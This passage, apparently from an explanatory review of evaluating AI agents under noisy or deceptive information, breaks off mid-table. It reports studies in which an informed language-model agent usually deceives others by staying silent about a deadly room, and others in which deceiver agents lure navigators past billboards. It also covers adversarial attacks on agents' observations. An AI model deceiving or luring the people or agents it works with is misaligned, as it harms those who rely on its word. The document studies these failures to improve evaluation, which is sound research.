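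The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73 per cent of 392 games, usually by keeping quiet or by suggesting the death room to someone else. It was honest in 79 games, in which it warned 237 uninformed agents. Casey and colleagues classified an agent as sceptical if it challenged the warning, asked for more justification or questioned the warning's credibility aloud. Of the sceptical agents, 44 per cent entered the death room, compared with 21 per cent of the others. The figures were 92 and 39 per cent for Grok 4.6, and 75 and 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

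The scoring rules help to explain why doubt was dangerous. Suppose an agent can share a safe room for 1 point or take an empty room that someone has warned it about. If it thinks the warning is true with probability *b*, the empty room is worth

2 × (1 − *b*) − *b* = 2 − 3*b*

This is more than 1 whenever *b* is less than one third, so an agent that strongly doubts the warning has a good reason to walk into the death room. It also has a reason to doubt, because a rival could invent a danger to keep a room to itself. But the researchers classified the informed agent as making a false statement about a room, or about its own knowledge, in only one of the 392 games.

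The association between scepticism and entering the death room doesn't prove that scepticism caused the deaths, because Casey and colleagues observed which agents were sceptical rather than assigning scepticism at random. Models differ in how often they voice doubts, and may also differ in how well they negotiate for a room. Comparisons within Grok and Claude Sonnet make these differences less likely to explain the whole gap, but the agents' situations could still contribute. The researchers counted vague hints and unexplained attempts to steer others away as honest warnings. An unclear warning could lead an agent both to ask questions and to choose badly, even if the questions did no harm.

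Casey and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that agents objected because the group's plan had already sent them to the death room. Only 15 of the 237 were in that position when the first warning came, and they were less sceptical than the rest.

A change to the instructions provides stronger evidence that the warnings could have worked. When the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew the location of the death room, the share of honest games in which at least one agent entered it fell from 88 to 0.4 per cent. Informed agents also named the room more often under these instructions, but this can't explain most of the improvement, because under the original instructions someone entered the room in 81 per cent of the games in which the informed agent had named it. The new instructions gave the agents a reason to believe that a warning might come from someone who knew.

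An experiment could settle the causal question by giving all agents the same warnings, some of them false, and instructing a random half of the agents to be sceptical. Without false warnings, an agent that believed everything would perform perfectly.

### Telling true messages from false ones

Three hypothetical agents illustrate the difference between being more sceptical and being better at telling true messages from false ones. Each receives 100 messages and makes a mistake when it follows a false message or ignores a true one.

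| Agent | Follows true messages | Follows false messages | Mistakes if 10 are false | Mistakes if 90 are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 80% | 17 | 73 |
| Doubtful | 30% | 20% | 65 | 25 |
| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 11 | 19 |

The doubtful agent is no better than the trusting one at telling true messages from false ones. For both, the rates of following true and false messages differ by 10 percentage points. The doubtful agent follows fewer messages of either kind, which helps only when many of them are false or when following a false one is especially harmful. The blind runner similarly ignores every opponent, whether or not the opponent is trying to mislead it.

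The discerning agent makes the fewest mistakes in both cases. GPT-5-mini came closest to this in the experiment with the unreliable peer. Becker and colleagues' warning also moved agents in this direction, since it reduced the harm from false passages with little measurable loss when passages were true. The doubtful and discerning agents would get the same result on a test with only false messages, so an evaluator has to include true messages as well, preferably some that the agent has a reason to doubt.

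## Whether training on noisy information helps

Including some bad information in training is the obvious way to produce an agent that can tell true messages from false ones. Two teams tested this with language-model agents in 2026 and got opposite results. In May, *Learning to Act under Noise* found that agents trained on a mixture of clean and noisy attempts did better than clean-trained agents in both noisy and clean tests. In October, Yu and colleagues found that agents that had learned from noisy tasks did worse than those that had learned from clean ones, even when the test contained the same kind of noise.

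### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

In the May experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on customer service tasks and everyday services such as food deliveries. The model attempted each task dozens of times, and with the researchers' method, NoisyAgent, up to half of these attempts were noisy. A second language model made the simulated user vague, contradictory or long-winded, or made the tools return errors, cut-off replies or wrong data. The goal and the grading stayed the same, so the agent still received an accurate score for a noisy attempt.

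The learning algorithm decides how strongly to encourage or discourage an attempt by comparing its reward, *r*, with the group's average, *μ*, in units of the group's standard deviation, *σ*:

advantage = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

NoisyAgent calculates *μ* and *σ* separately for the clean and the noisy attempts at each task. Suppose six of ten clean attempts succeed and two of ten noisy attempts do. If all 20 were in one group, every success would get an advantage of 1.22 and every failure −0.82. Clean attempts would then average 0.41 and noisy ones −0.41, a difference that reflects only which version of the task the agent received. With separate groups, both averages are zero. A success under noise gets 2.0 and a clean success 0.82, so the rarer success has more influence on what the agent learns.

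Training begins with clean attempts only. The program then measures the gap between the success rates of clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. When the gap falls below 0.05, or five percentage points, it increases the share of noisy attempts and the severity of the noise. This rule has a weakness, because an agent that fails nearly everything also has a small gap. On travel bookings, a clean-trained Qwen3-8B scored 4.50 per cent in the clean test and 2.75 per cent in the noisy one, which would count as successful adaptation under the rule.

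To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested Qwen3-8B on delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Mixed attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Mixed attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

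Training with noise in every attempt worked worse than training with none, even in the noisy test, possibly because noise can leave the agent with no successes to learn from. The researchers discarded any group of attempts that all earned the same reward. If a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the chance that 32 independent attempts all fail is about 3 per cent. If noise cuts its success rate to 2 per cent, that chance rises to about 52 per cent. Removing the clean attempts also removes the gap that controls the schedule, so this version probably lacked a gradual start.

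Mixing accounts for most of the improvement over clean training. The rising difficulty added 1.5 points in the noisy test, which is six successes in 400 attempts and could be chance. The full method's advantage over clean training is better supported, because it appeared for both models in all six types of task. On average, the full method scored about 4.2 points higher in the noisy test and 1.5 points higher in the clean one. The researchers repeated the tests four times, but this doesn't measure how much the results would differ after a second training run.

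The errors in the noisy test, AgentNoiseBench, fall into much the same categories as those in training, so the results are evidence about familiar kinds of noise. It is also unclear how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks. The main text describes the training tasks as automatically generated, while an appendix lists their source as the two benchmarks that AgentNoiseBench is based on. Any overlap would have helped the clean-trained agents too, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between the methods.

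### How much clean training already carried over

The same results can show how much of the benefit of clean training remained under noise. The table gives the clean-trained model's gain over the untrained model, in percentage points, for each type of task in each test. The clean-trained model used the same learning algorithm as NoisyAgent.

| Tasks | 8B: clean gain | 8B: noisy gain | 8B: carried over | 32B: clean gain | 32B: noisy gain | 32B: carried over |
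|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 11.18 | 7.68 | 69% | 9.43 | 6.58 | 70% |
| Airline | 10.50 | 9.50 | 90% | 8.50 | 7.50 | 88% |
| Telecom | 16.45 | 13.38 | 81% | 14.91 | 12.71 | 85% |
| Delivery | 7.50 | 4.25 | 57% | 4.25 | 4.25 | 100% |
| In-store | 7.50 | 6.50 | 87% | 4.50 | 2.75 | 61% |
| Travel | 2.75 | 2.00 | 73% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

In total, about 80 per cent of the gains from standard training carried over to noisy conditions. *Learning to Act under Noise* says these gains "diminish substantially in the presence of noise", which fits some rows, such as delivery tasks with the smaller model, but is too strong for the results as a whole. In retail, the 32B model's gain as a proportion of its starting score was slightly larger with noise (21 per cent) than without it (19 per cent).

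Clean training did not make the models less sensitive to noise, though. In the noisy test, the untrained 32B model kept 63 per cent of its clean retail score, the clean-trained model kept 64 per cent, and the model trained with NoisyAgent kept 72 per cent. Clean training seems to have made the model better at the tasks in general, which helped in both tests, while NoisyAgent's mixed training seems to have also taught it something about coping with errors.

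NoisyAgent training probably didn't teach the model a habit of checking. In noisy retail tasks, the 8B model made 13.9 tool calls per episode before training, 13.7 after clean training and 11.4 after NoisyAgent training. The NoisyAgent model also wrote about twice as much to the user. In one example, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse, and the tools sometimes failed. The untrained model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then began recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The NoisyAgent model processed both returns at once.

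In 78 per cent of the 23 retail tasks that the NoisyAgent model completed and the untrained model did not, the researchers found that the untrained model had gathered the right information but failed to act on it. This comparison doesn't show what the noise contributed, because clean training might have fixed many of the same failures. It does suggest that much of the benefit came from staying on task after an error. A walker on the ten-fork path needs a different skill, because a false sign produces no error message to recover from.

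### Lessons written from noisy experience

Yu and colleagues had agents work through 50 training tasks three times and revise their written lessons as they went. The researchers used another 30 tasks to help choose which version of the lessons to freeze for the final test. They compared three learning methods on two models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, across six benchmarks that included spreadsheets, scanned documents and simulated household chores.

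Learning without noise raised the average score by 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the method and the model. The next table shows how much of this gain remained when one of four kinds of noise affected learning but the test was clean.

| Noise during learning | What changed | Share of clean gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The request included irrelevant background, details or suggestions | 42.1% |
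| Evidence | The agent also saw near-duplicates, unrelated material or repeated observations | 25.5% |
| Record | About a quarter of the text was missing from the log the agent learned from | 34.4% |
| Pairing | Some attempts carried the result of a different attempt | 35.5% |

Noise removed more than half of the gain from learning in every case. The losses are much smaller as a share of the total score, between 3.9 and 4.9 per cent, because the models could already do most of the tasks without lessons, but the gain is the better measure of learning. Of the 24 combinations of method, model and noise, 23 scored below clean learning, and five scored below an agent with no lessons.

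Most of this counts as noise in the sense used here, since nobody chose the missing text or the mismatched results for their effect on the agent. The evidence noise is a borderline case because, for the scanned documents, the model that wrote the distracting material was given the correct answer so that it could place plausible alternatives nearby. It was not given the answer for the spreadsheets.

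### The crossed comparison

Finding out whether noisy learning prepares an agent for noise requires testing it in noisy conditions. Yu and colleagues therefore paired both clean and noisy learning with both clean and noisy tests for one method, ACE, on spreadsheet tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In ACE, a model reflects on each attempt and adds rules to a playbook, which the agent reads before each later task.

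| Learning | Clean test | Instruction noise | Evidence noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.58% | 83.75% | 82.50% |
| Clean | 90.00% | 77.50% | 78.75% |
| Instruction noise | 74.58% | 71.25% | – |
| Evidence noise | 74.17% | – | 70.00% |

Matched learning did worse than clean learning by 6.25 points under instruction noise and 8.75 points under evidence noise. It did 12.5 points worse than no learning under both. Compared with no learning, clean learning gained 10.42 points in the clean test but lost 6.25 points under instruction noise and 3.75 under evidence noise.

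This table is a weak basis for generalising because it covers only one method, one benchmark and one model, and the combination was unusually fragile. Learning from noisy instructions or evidence lowered ACE's score here by about 17 per cent relative to its clean score, while the average loss from noisy learning on spreadsheets was 5.7 per cent. SkillOpt, a method that accepts a new version of its lessons only if it improves results on the selection tasks, showed no such weakness to instruction noise. With the same model, lessons it learned from clean information averaged 77.74 per cent across the six benchmarks when the test instructions were noisy, compared with 77.71 per cent in the clean test.

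The noisy-learning conditions also added noise to the tasks used to select a version of the playbook, so the poor results may come partly from selecting the wrong version and not only from the playbook's lessons.

Surprisingly, the agent without lessons scored higher with noise than without it. The difference of 4.17 points under instruction noise is only ten successes in 240 attempts (80 tasks, three runs each), so it may be chance. Still, the noise was not making the spreadsheets harder for an untrained agent. The problem seems to be the combination of the noise with the playbook.

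Individual cases support this. In one, the agent with clean lessons finished a spreadsheet task in 13 steps when the request was clean. When the request contained extra sentences, it used all 40 allowed steps without submitting an answer, while the agent without lessons succeeded. The playbook required the agent to list and reconcile every worksheet before writing anything, and the added text gave it more to reconcile.

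### Whether the noise reached the learner

An agent can appear to resist noise because its learning inputs contained no noise. Yu and colleagues therefore recorded what their learning methods received in the spreadsheet tasks. For ACE, every learning input contained noise under instruction and record noise, as did 97 per cent under evidence noise. Pairing noise affected only 32 of 150 inputs (21 per cent), because random delays often left the results in their original order. Yet pairing noise lowered ACE's score from 90.00 to 80.00, more than record noise, which lowered it to 83.33.

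The researchers report that record noise reached all the inputs of RethinkSkill, another of the methods, but they describe it in the appendix as learning from scores and the grader's comments, which record noise leaves intact. If the appendix is right, RethinkSkill's 6.4 per cent loss under record noise with DeepSeek was ordinary variation between runs, and losses of that size elsewhere in the results would need more caution.

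Agents can also learn nothing from training on noisy information. In one audited run of ACE with GPT-5.2, on a benchmark of related workflows, the selection step rejected every revised playbook under three of the four kinds of noise and kept the original empty one. These agents scored about as well as the agent with clean lessons, but only because their empty playbooks contained no harmful lessons.

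Some of the surviving lessons were wrong in ways that matched the noise. One playbook learned from cluttered workbooks included advice to treat worksheets that the task didn't name as distractions and leave them alone. On a clean task, the agent calculated the correct value but put it in a spare column instead of the main data. With pairing noise, the model sometimes saw a successful attempt marked as a failure, invented a reason for the failure and wrote a rule to prevent it. When parts of the log were missing, 63 per cent of reflections mentioned garbled or truncated output, compared with 7 per cent after clean learning. Those reflections described the log fairly, but the tools had worked properly, so a rule to distrust them was not useful to the agent.

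### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. In the spreadsheet comparison, nearly every learning input was noisy, so the closest equivalent in the May experiment is the version with noise in every attempt. That version also did worse than clean training in the noisy test, with 13.25 per cent against 16.00. Both experiments therefore suggest that constant noise makes training less effective. The version that succeeded let the agent attempt the same task with and without noise, but Yu and colleagues did not test a mixture of clean and noisy instructions or evidence. The most useful next step would be to repeat their crossed comparison with half of the training attempts clean.

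Another difference is that NoisyAgent's training changed weights, while the other experiment changed written lessons. NoisyAgent used at least 51,200 attempts, based on the lower of two sets of figures in the paper, compared with 150 for each set of written lessons. Random errors are more likely to cancel out over thousands of small weight changes, whereas a written rule can turn one misleading episode into advice for every later task. But this can't be the whole explanation, because weight updates also failed when every attempt was noisy.

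More practice did not improve the written lessons from noisy training either. Agents in the Indoor-Training Effect experiments may have done better when trained without noise because their practice was limited, which would suggest that matched training eventually catches up. In the spreadsheet tasks, going from one pass through the training set to three raised the clean-trained agent's score from 85.00 to 90.00 per cent in a clean test, but the noise-trained agent's score fell from 76.25 to 73.75 per cent. Each condition was run only once, and the agents repeated the same 50 tasks, so they gained little new information from the extra passes.

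A third possible explanation is the difference between noise in what an agent observes and noise in what it learns from. NoisyAgent added noise during the agent's attempts but graded them correctly. Pairing noise leaves the inputs intact but corrupts the learning signal, and it did considerable damage even though about four fifths of the inputs were correctly paired. Mixing in clean experience may therefore help only if the learner gets accurate feedback on the noisy part.

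Wrong verdicts do not have to ruin learning if they are random and the learner has enough attempts. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5, and a fraction *e* of results are reversed at random. An action that succeeds with probability *p* then appears to succeed with probability

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*)

With *e* = 0.2, the better action appears to succeed 62 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, so the learner needs about 2.8 times as many attempts to detect it. An agent with tens of thousands of attempts can still detect the gap, but one with 150 probably can't.

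If the errors favour the worse action, more attempts won't help. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Trust Experience* that misleading feedback can be more consistent than accurate feedback from a random environment, so a learner that relies only on immediate results may settle confidently on the wrong belief. They propose multiplying each update by an estimate of how far to trust the experience, based on how steadily the learner's behaviour is changing. When they corrupted a reinforcement-learning agent's rewards, its trust fell, then recovered gradually once the rewards were accurate again. They also found that a classifier's accuracy could recover while its internal uncertainty still reflected the early bad data, so recovered accuracy doesn't prove that a learner has corrected its beliefs.

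### False alarms in five grid worlds

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) partly tests these explanations. A frozen language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved around five small grid worlds. After each of three rounds, it reviewed three episodes and revised the rules it had written from experience. It saw its ordinary reward, but Gallego judged it by a hidden score that also took safety into account. The only clue to that score was a warning after each dangerous step.

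Gallego then added false alarms after safe steps, with a probability of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Real dangers always triggered a warning. The agent learned from these noisy warnings through written lessons, with no clean episodes mixed in, so all three explanations would predict trouble.

| World | What the agent should do | No lessons | Lessons, no false alarms | Lessons, false-alarm rate 0.5 |
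|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch | Leave alone a button that prevents interruption | 38 | 42 | unchanged |
| Whisky and Gold | Avoid an item that makes later moves random | −4 | 44 | unchanged |
| Side Effects | Avoid pushing a box into a corner | 38 | 43 | 35 |
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden tile even when unsupervised | 17 | 41 | 17 |
| Boat Race | Keep going clockwise | 20 | 20 | unchanged |

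Gallego reports that performance fell by only 15 per cent on average at the highest rate of false alarms, but the effect varied widely between worlds. In two worlds the agent kept the whole benefit of its lessons, and in two others it lost all of it. In Side Effects, one of the worlds where it lost the benefit, the agent kept 81 per cent of its score, but an agent with no lessons would have done slightly better. In Boat Race the model already behaved safely, so there was no benefit to lose.

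Even the two losses may not be due to the false alarms. Gallego's main experiment had no false alarms, yet the final score still varied across three runs, from 35 to 43 in Side Effects and from 17 to 41 in Absent Supervisor.

Still, the two successes show that written lessons can work when the feedback is noisy, although the conditions were favourable. Gallego told the model that warnings might occasionally be wrong, and the model met the same few cells again and again. The errors were also all false alarms, so a step that once passed without a warning had to be safe. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5, a safe step repeated in nine episodes has only a 0.2 per cent chance of triggering a warning every time. The model didn't know that the only errors were false alarms, but some of its rules relied on repetition, such as calling an action dangerous only after warnings in at least two episodes.

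The agents with written playbooks had much less opportunity to compare attempts at the same task. They saw each task only three times, and nobody told them that a log might be incomplete or a result might belong to another attempt. Pairing noise also produced errors in both directions. A learner's ability to detect noise by comparison may matter more than whether it stores what it learns in words or weights. This would also fit the success of NoisyAgent, which compared many attempts at the same task.

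In one world, Boat Race, the agent did worse with less noise. It went the wrong way round the track and scored −10 at a false-alarm rate of 0.05, while higher rates did no harm. Because of this world, the average across all five was at most 0.70 of the clean result at a rate of 0.05, compared with 0.85 at a rate of 0.5. Gallego suggests that the model treated a few false alarms as real but a large number as noise. That is plausible, since three episodes of 20 steps would produce about three false alarms and no true ones. But Gemini 3 Flash also ended with a score of only 2.7 in this world in one run without false alarms, so the dip could be chance.

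### Training against deceivers

Sinha and colleagues trained agents against deceptive opponents, which none of the experiments above did. In their simulated New York, navigating agents received advice from each other and from agents that tried to lure them past billboards. Both groups began as copies of Qwen3-4B. After each round, a larger model helped prepare 3,600 examples of desirable behaviour and 1,500 of undesirable behaviour for further training.

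If this training produced selective trust, the navigators should have become more willing to follow good advice but no more willing to follow bad advice. Good advice here means another navigator's suggestion to go somewhere without a billboard, and bad advice means a deceiver's suggestion to go to a billboard.

| Version | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Difference | Arrived | Visited a billboard |
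|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2 | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Run 5 | 12.8% | 9.0% | 3.8 | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Run 8 | 16.9% | 6.1% | 10.8 | 44.7% | 70.7% |
| Run 10 | 16.5% | 7.3% | 9.2 | 57.3% | 76.0% |

The navigators moved somewhat towards selective trust. The difference between the two rates roughly doubled from the untrained version to run 8, and it was larger in every run from 8 to 10 than in any version up to run 5. But the navigators ignored more than 83 per cent of good advice throughout. Some of these refusals may have been sensible, because a place without a billboard is not necessarily on the way to an agent's destination.

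The improvement in judgement did not reliably protect the agents over a whole journey. By run 10, as many of them visited a billboard as before training. Susceptibility was 57 per cent among agents contacted once by a deceiver and 95 per cent among those contacted several times. The gap may arise because agents that wandered for longer met more deceivers, but it also fits these agents' tendency to resist at first and give in later.

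The arrival rate is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks. It rose and fell between rounds, and the highest figure is the best of nine trained versions, each with only 150 agents and its own set of deceivers. Sinha and colleagues trained no navigators in a city without deceivers, so it is unclear whether the agents became more selective because they had practised against deceivers or because they had more navigation training.

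## What a harsh test can and cannot show

A harsh test measures an agent's survival rate and score on one set of tasks with one kind of bad information. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the agent is robust, whether its training caused its failures, or whether it could also withstand deliberate deception. Each of these conclusions depends on further assumptions, which an evaluator can often check by adding one more group of agents or one more test condition.

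### "It scores well in clean conditions, so it is robust"

This inference assumes that whatever earns a high score with accurate information will also earn one with bad information. That was largely true in *Learning to Act under Noise*, where about 80 per cent of the gains from clean training carried over to noisy tests. But the best agent in clean conditions can also be one of the worst in harsh ones. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training methods on a simulated running robot, with the same size limit for random and deliberate errors.

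| Training method | Accurate observations | Random errors | Most damaging errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard algorithm | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 |
| VALT-EPS, trained with simulated attacks | 6,027 | 5,900 | 4,647 |
| PPO, a standard algorithm | 5,917 | 5,674 | −128 |

Of the ten agents, SAC ranked first with accurate observations but ninth under the most damaging errors, while VALT-EPS rose from fourth to first. An evaluator who ran the harsh test only on the agent with the best clean score would have tested SAC and missed VALT-EPS, the most robust agent. Running both tests on every candidate avoids this problem. Rankings can also reverse under ordinary noise, as they did when Yu and colleagues compared agents with and without written lessons.

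A second premise is that the clean score describes what the agent does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The same five passed an average of 85.8 per cent of families when passing required answering all four variants correctly four times each.

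Scoring whole families turned small differences between models into large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Some widening is inevitable, because a model completes a family only if all 16 answers are correct. Astra got 97.8 per cent of single answers right, and if its errors had been independent, it would have completed only 70 per cent of families. It completed 92.4 per cent because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on every attempt and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

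Erratic errors make any long task risky, while an opponent can look for consistent errors and exploit them. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the results are weak evidence of how often models fail on everyday questions. The questions also contained no deliberately corrupted information and needed no tools. Even so, an evaluator who tests an agent once on each task, in clean conditions, could easily mistake an erratic agent for a dependable one.

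### "It fell under the harsh test, so clean training is to blame"

An agent can lose points because it relied on false information or because it lacked true information. *Don't Blindly Trust It* separates the two by adding a condition in which the agent's search tool returns no evidence. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered questions that required several searches. It scored 44.8 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones when the search results were accurate, 22.3 with no evidence, and 4.7 with passages from the wrong pages. About 22 points of the 40-point fall would have occurred if the tool had returned nothing, and the other 18 came from misleading passages.

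Blaming clean training for a failure also requires evidence that different training would have helped. Nakanishi and colleagues trained PPO and SAC agents on accurate observations for a one-legged robot. Under the most damaging errors, PPO lost 71 per cent of its clean score and SAC lost 7 per cent. Both were trained on clean information, so clean training alone can't explain the difference.

The missing comparison is with a matched agent, one trained in the same noisy conditions as the test. If that agent also does badly, the test may be hard for any agent, or the learning method may cope poorly with noise. In Yu and colleagues' spreadsheet test, the matched agents did worse than the clean-trained ones, so replacing clean experience with noisy experience would have lowered performance. Measuring how much of the original skill was lost also requires a comparison with an untrained agent.

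### A crossed design

A crossed design provides all these comparisons by testing agents from each training condition under every test condition. The survival rates below are invented. Each row is a group of agents, and all the trained groups used the same learning algorithm and had the same amount of practice.

| Training | Clean test | Noisy test | Deceptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15% | 10% |
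| Clean | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Noisy | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Deceptive | 80% | 70% | 65% |

The clean-trained row shows the effect of the shift, with scores falling by 35 points under noise and 75 under deception. Comparing two agents in the same harsh test shows the benefit of matched training. Training with noise adds 20 points in the noisy test (80 against 60), and training with deception adds 45 in the deceptive test (65 against 20). Such training also lowers these agents' clean-test scores by 5 and 15 points, respectively, relative to the clean-trained agent.

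In this example, different training could have prevented the loss of at least 20 of the 35 points lost under noise. The remaining 15 may be unavoidable, or a better training method might recover some of them. Clean training still helped considerably. Compared with the untrained row, it added 75 points in the clean test and 45 in the noisy one, so 60 per cent of the gain carried over. Only 10 points, or 13 per cent, carried over to the deceptive test.

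Which agent to use depends on how often deception occurs. If a share *q* of episodes is deceptive and the rest are clean, the clean-trained agent survives 95 − 75*q* per cent of the time and the deception-trained agent 80 − 15*q*. The clean-trained agent therefore survives more often when *q* is below 0.25, and the deception-trained agent when it is above. The noise-trained agent is never the best choice for this mixture, although it would be for a noisy job without deception.

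Filling in the deceptive column requires a separate search for damaging lies against the agent in each row. Lies chosen to defeat the clean-trained agent might miss the other agents' weaknesses, which would make those agents look better than they are.

Making an agent robust to errors can lower its score with accurate observations by nearly half, or not at all. With accurate observations, VALT-EPS scored 45 per cent less than SAC for the running robot but slightly more for a two-legged walker (5,901 against 5,866). Under the most damaging errors, it scored about ten times as much as SAC for the walker.

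Crossing training methods with rules for choosing actions can also separate what an agent has learned from how it uses it. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) combined different ways of learning the value of actions with two rules for choosing an action during the test. Under the first rule, the agent took the action with the highest estimated value. Under the second, it considered every state it might really be in and took the action with the best worst case. Most of the robustness in the three small tasks came from the second rule. Agents trained on attacked data with an ordinary learning target did about as well as standard agents, so exposure to attacks was not enough. The second rule could also make agents too cautious when there was no attacker.

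### "It held up, so it is robust"

An agent can do well on a harsh test because it never encountered the false information. In the BACKDROP tests, one model saw the misleading request in only half of its runs. If an agent's success rate falls from 80 to 70 per cent but it encountered the false information in only half of its runs, the fall in those runs could be 20 points. The evaluator can't safely measure this by comparing runs with and without exposure, since agents that open more files may differ in other ways. A better control is to put the false information where every agent has to read it, then confirm from the logs that it reached them. Yu and colleagues similarly checked what reached their learning methods.

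High retention may also mean that the agent scored poorly even on clean information, so it had little performance to lose. Comparing its clean score with the row for the untrained agent shows whether this happened.

Even an agent that did well despite receiving the bad information may have coped because it had trained on that kind of error. The agents in *Learning to Act under Noise*, for instance, were tested on much the same kinds of noise as they had trained on. Wibowo and colleagues point out that success under one change does not establish success under another. For example, *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* reports that the few language-model agents that resisted false content still fell into structural traps at high rates.

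The usual control is to hold out one kind of noise from training. With four kinds, an evaluator can train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each has been held out. For language models whose training data is unknown, evaluators have to write new material and keep it private. Kelly and colleagues withhold 432 of their 544 questions for this reason.

### "It is robust to noise, so it is robust to deception"

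This does not follow, because a liar chooses which errors to introduce, so they are not a fair sample of all possible errors. If an agent handles 99 per cent of possible errors correctly, a random error defeats it 1 per cent of the time. A liar who knows its weakness defeats it every time, and one who doesn't but can try 100 random errors has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

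The running robot trained with PPO lost only 4 per cent of its score under random errors, but lost all of it under deliberate errors of the same maximum size. The one-legged robot trained with SAC withstood both. Testing with random errors alone could not have shown this difference, because both robots withstood them.

If an evaluator has found the worst errors within a limit, random errors within that limit can't produce a lower average score. But the search for the worst errors may have missed them. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked a four-legged robot that had trained with a method meant to make it robust. One learned attack lowered its score from 6,790 to 3,351, while another lowered it to 68. An attack's success can also depend on where its search begins, so *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) repeated each attack from five random starting points and reported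 the lowest success rate.

An evaluator who wants to make claims about deception should use more than one method to train or search for an adversary against the frozen agent, and should treat the agent's lowest score as an upper limit on its true worst-case score.

### Should a test go far beyond training?

One argument for extreme tests is that rare failures are hard to see. If one sign in a thousand is false, a walker that always follows signs dies on about 1 per cent of its ten-fork walks, and a test of 100 walks has a 37 per cent chance of recording no deaths. If one sign in ten is false, it dies on 65 per cent of walks, and the same test would almost certainly reveal the problem. Rare failures can matter a great deal. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic.

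Mild tests can also fail to separate good agents from bad ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) inserted tool faults with a probability of 20 per cent and, separately, changed the names and formats that tools used. Most of their 15 models scored near the maximum for robustness to both. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning separated the models much better. The models may be robust to technical faults, or these faults may have been too easy to handle, and only a harder version of the test could distinguish between these explanations.

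Agents may be used in conditions far outside their training. A developer can't anticipate every stale file or dishonest message an agent will meet, so it is realistic for a test to differ somewhat from training.

The choice of extreme conditions can be arbitrary. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied physical properties such as the length of a pole that an agent had to balance. It set the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on fixed values would struggle in the moderate version and fail in the extreme one. Failure in the extreme version therefore resulted partly from this choice, and gives little evidence of how often such poles occur.

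A very harsh test can also make every agent fail. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, four older models scored between 39.1 and 65.8 with accurate search results, but only between 0.1 and 4.7 with passages from the wrong pages. Differences that small are not a sound basis for choosing a model. The researchers called this condition deliberately severe and added gentler ones. With wrong but plausible passages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still worse than with no evidence. When only the early results were misleading and later searches could return accurate ones, it scored 39.1, which showed an ability to recover that the severe condition had hidden.

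On balance, harsh tests are better at finding failures than at predicting how often those failures will happen. On the ten-fork path, an evaluator can calculate the result of a mild test from that of a harsh one because every false sign ends the walk of an agent that follows it, but few real tasks have such a simple rule.

Testing at several error rates helps because anyone who knows their own error rate can find the matching result. For the follower, survival would be 99 per cent with one false sign in a thousand, 90 per cent with one in a hundred, 35 per cent with one in ten and 3 per cent with three in ten. This severity curve covers only one kind of error, so tests on held-out kinds are needed as well. Neither test shows much about how an agent would perform against an opponent who changes tactics.

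An adaptive adversary, which looks for new weaknesses after each defence, partly solves that problem. Repeated attacks on the Go program KataGo exposed weaknesses that remained after its developers had trained it on a fixed set of positions. But an adversary in the laboratory may have unlimited attempts and full access to the agent, while a real swindler might have one attempt and no access. The result shows how the agent performs against an opponent with those advantages.

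### Episodes, tasks and training runs

Chance alone can produce a convincing difference between two survival rates. For a survival rate *p* measured over *n* independent episodes, the 95 per cent interval extends in each direction by about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 episodes and survival near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Halving it takes 400 episodes. For the difference between two such agents, the margin is about 14 points either way, and reducing it to 5 takes roughly 770 episodes per agent. The formula is unreliable near 0 and 100 per cent. An agent that survives all 100 episodes could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

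Pairing extracts more from the same number of episodes. The evaluator gives the agent the same tasks in both conditions and counts how many outcomes change. Here is an invented result for 100 tasks:

| | Succeeds in harsh test | Fails in harsh test |
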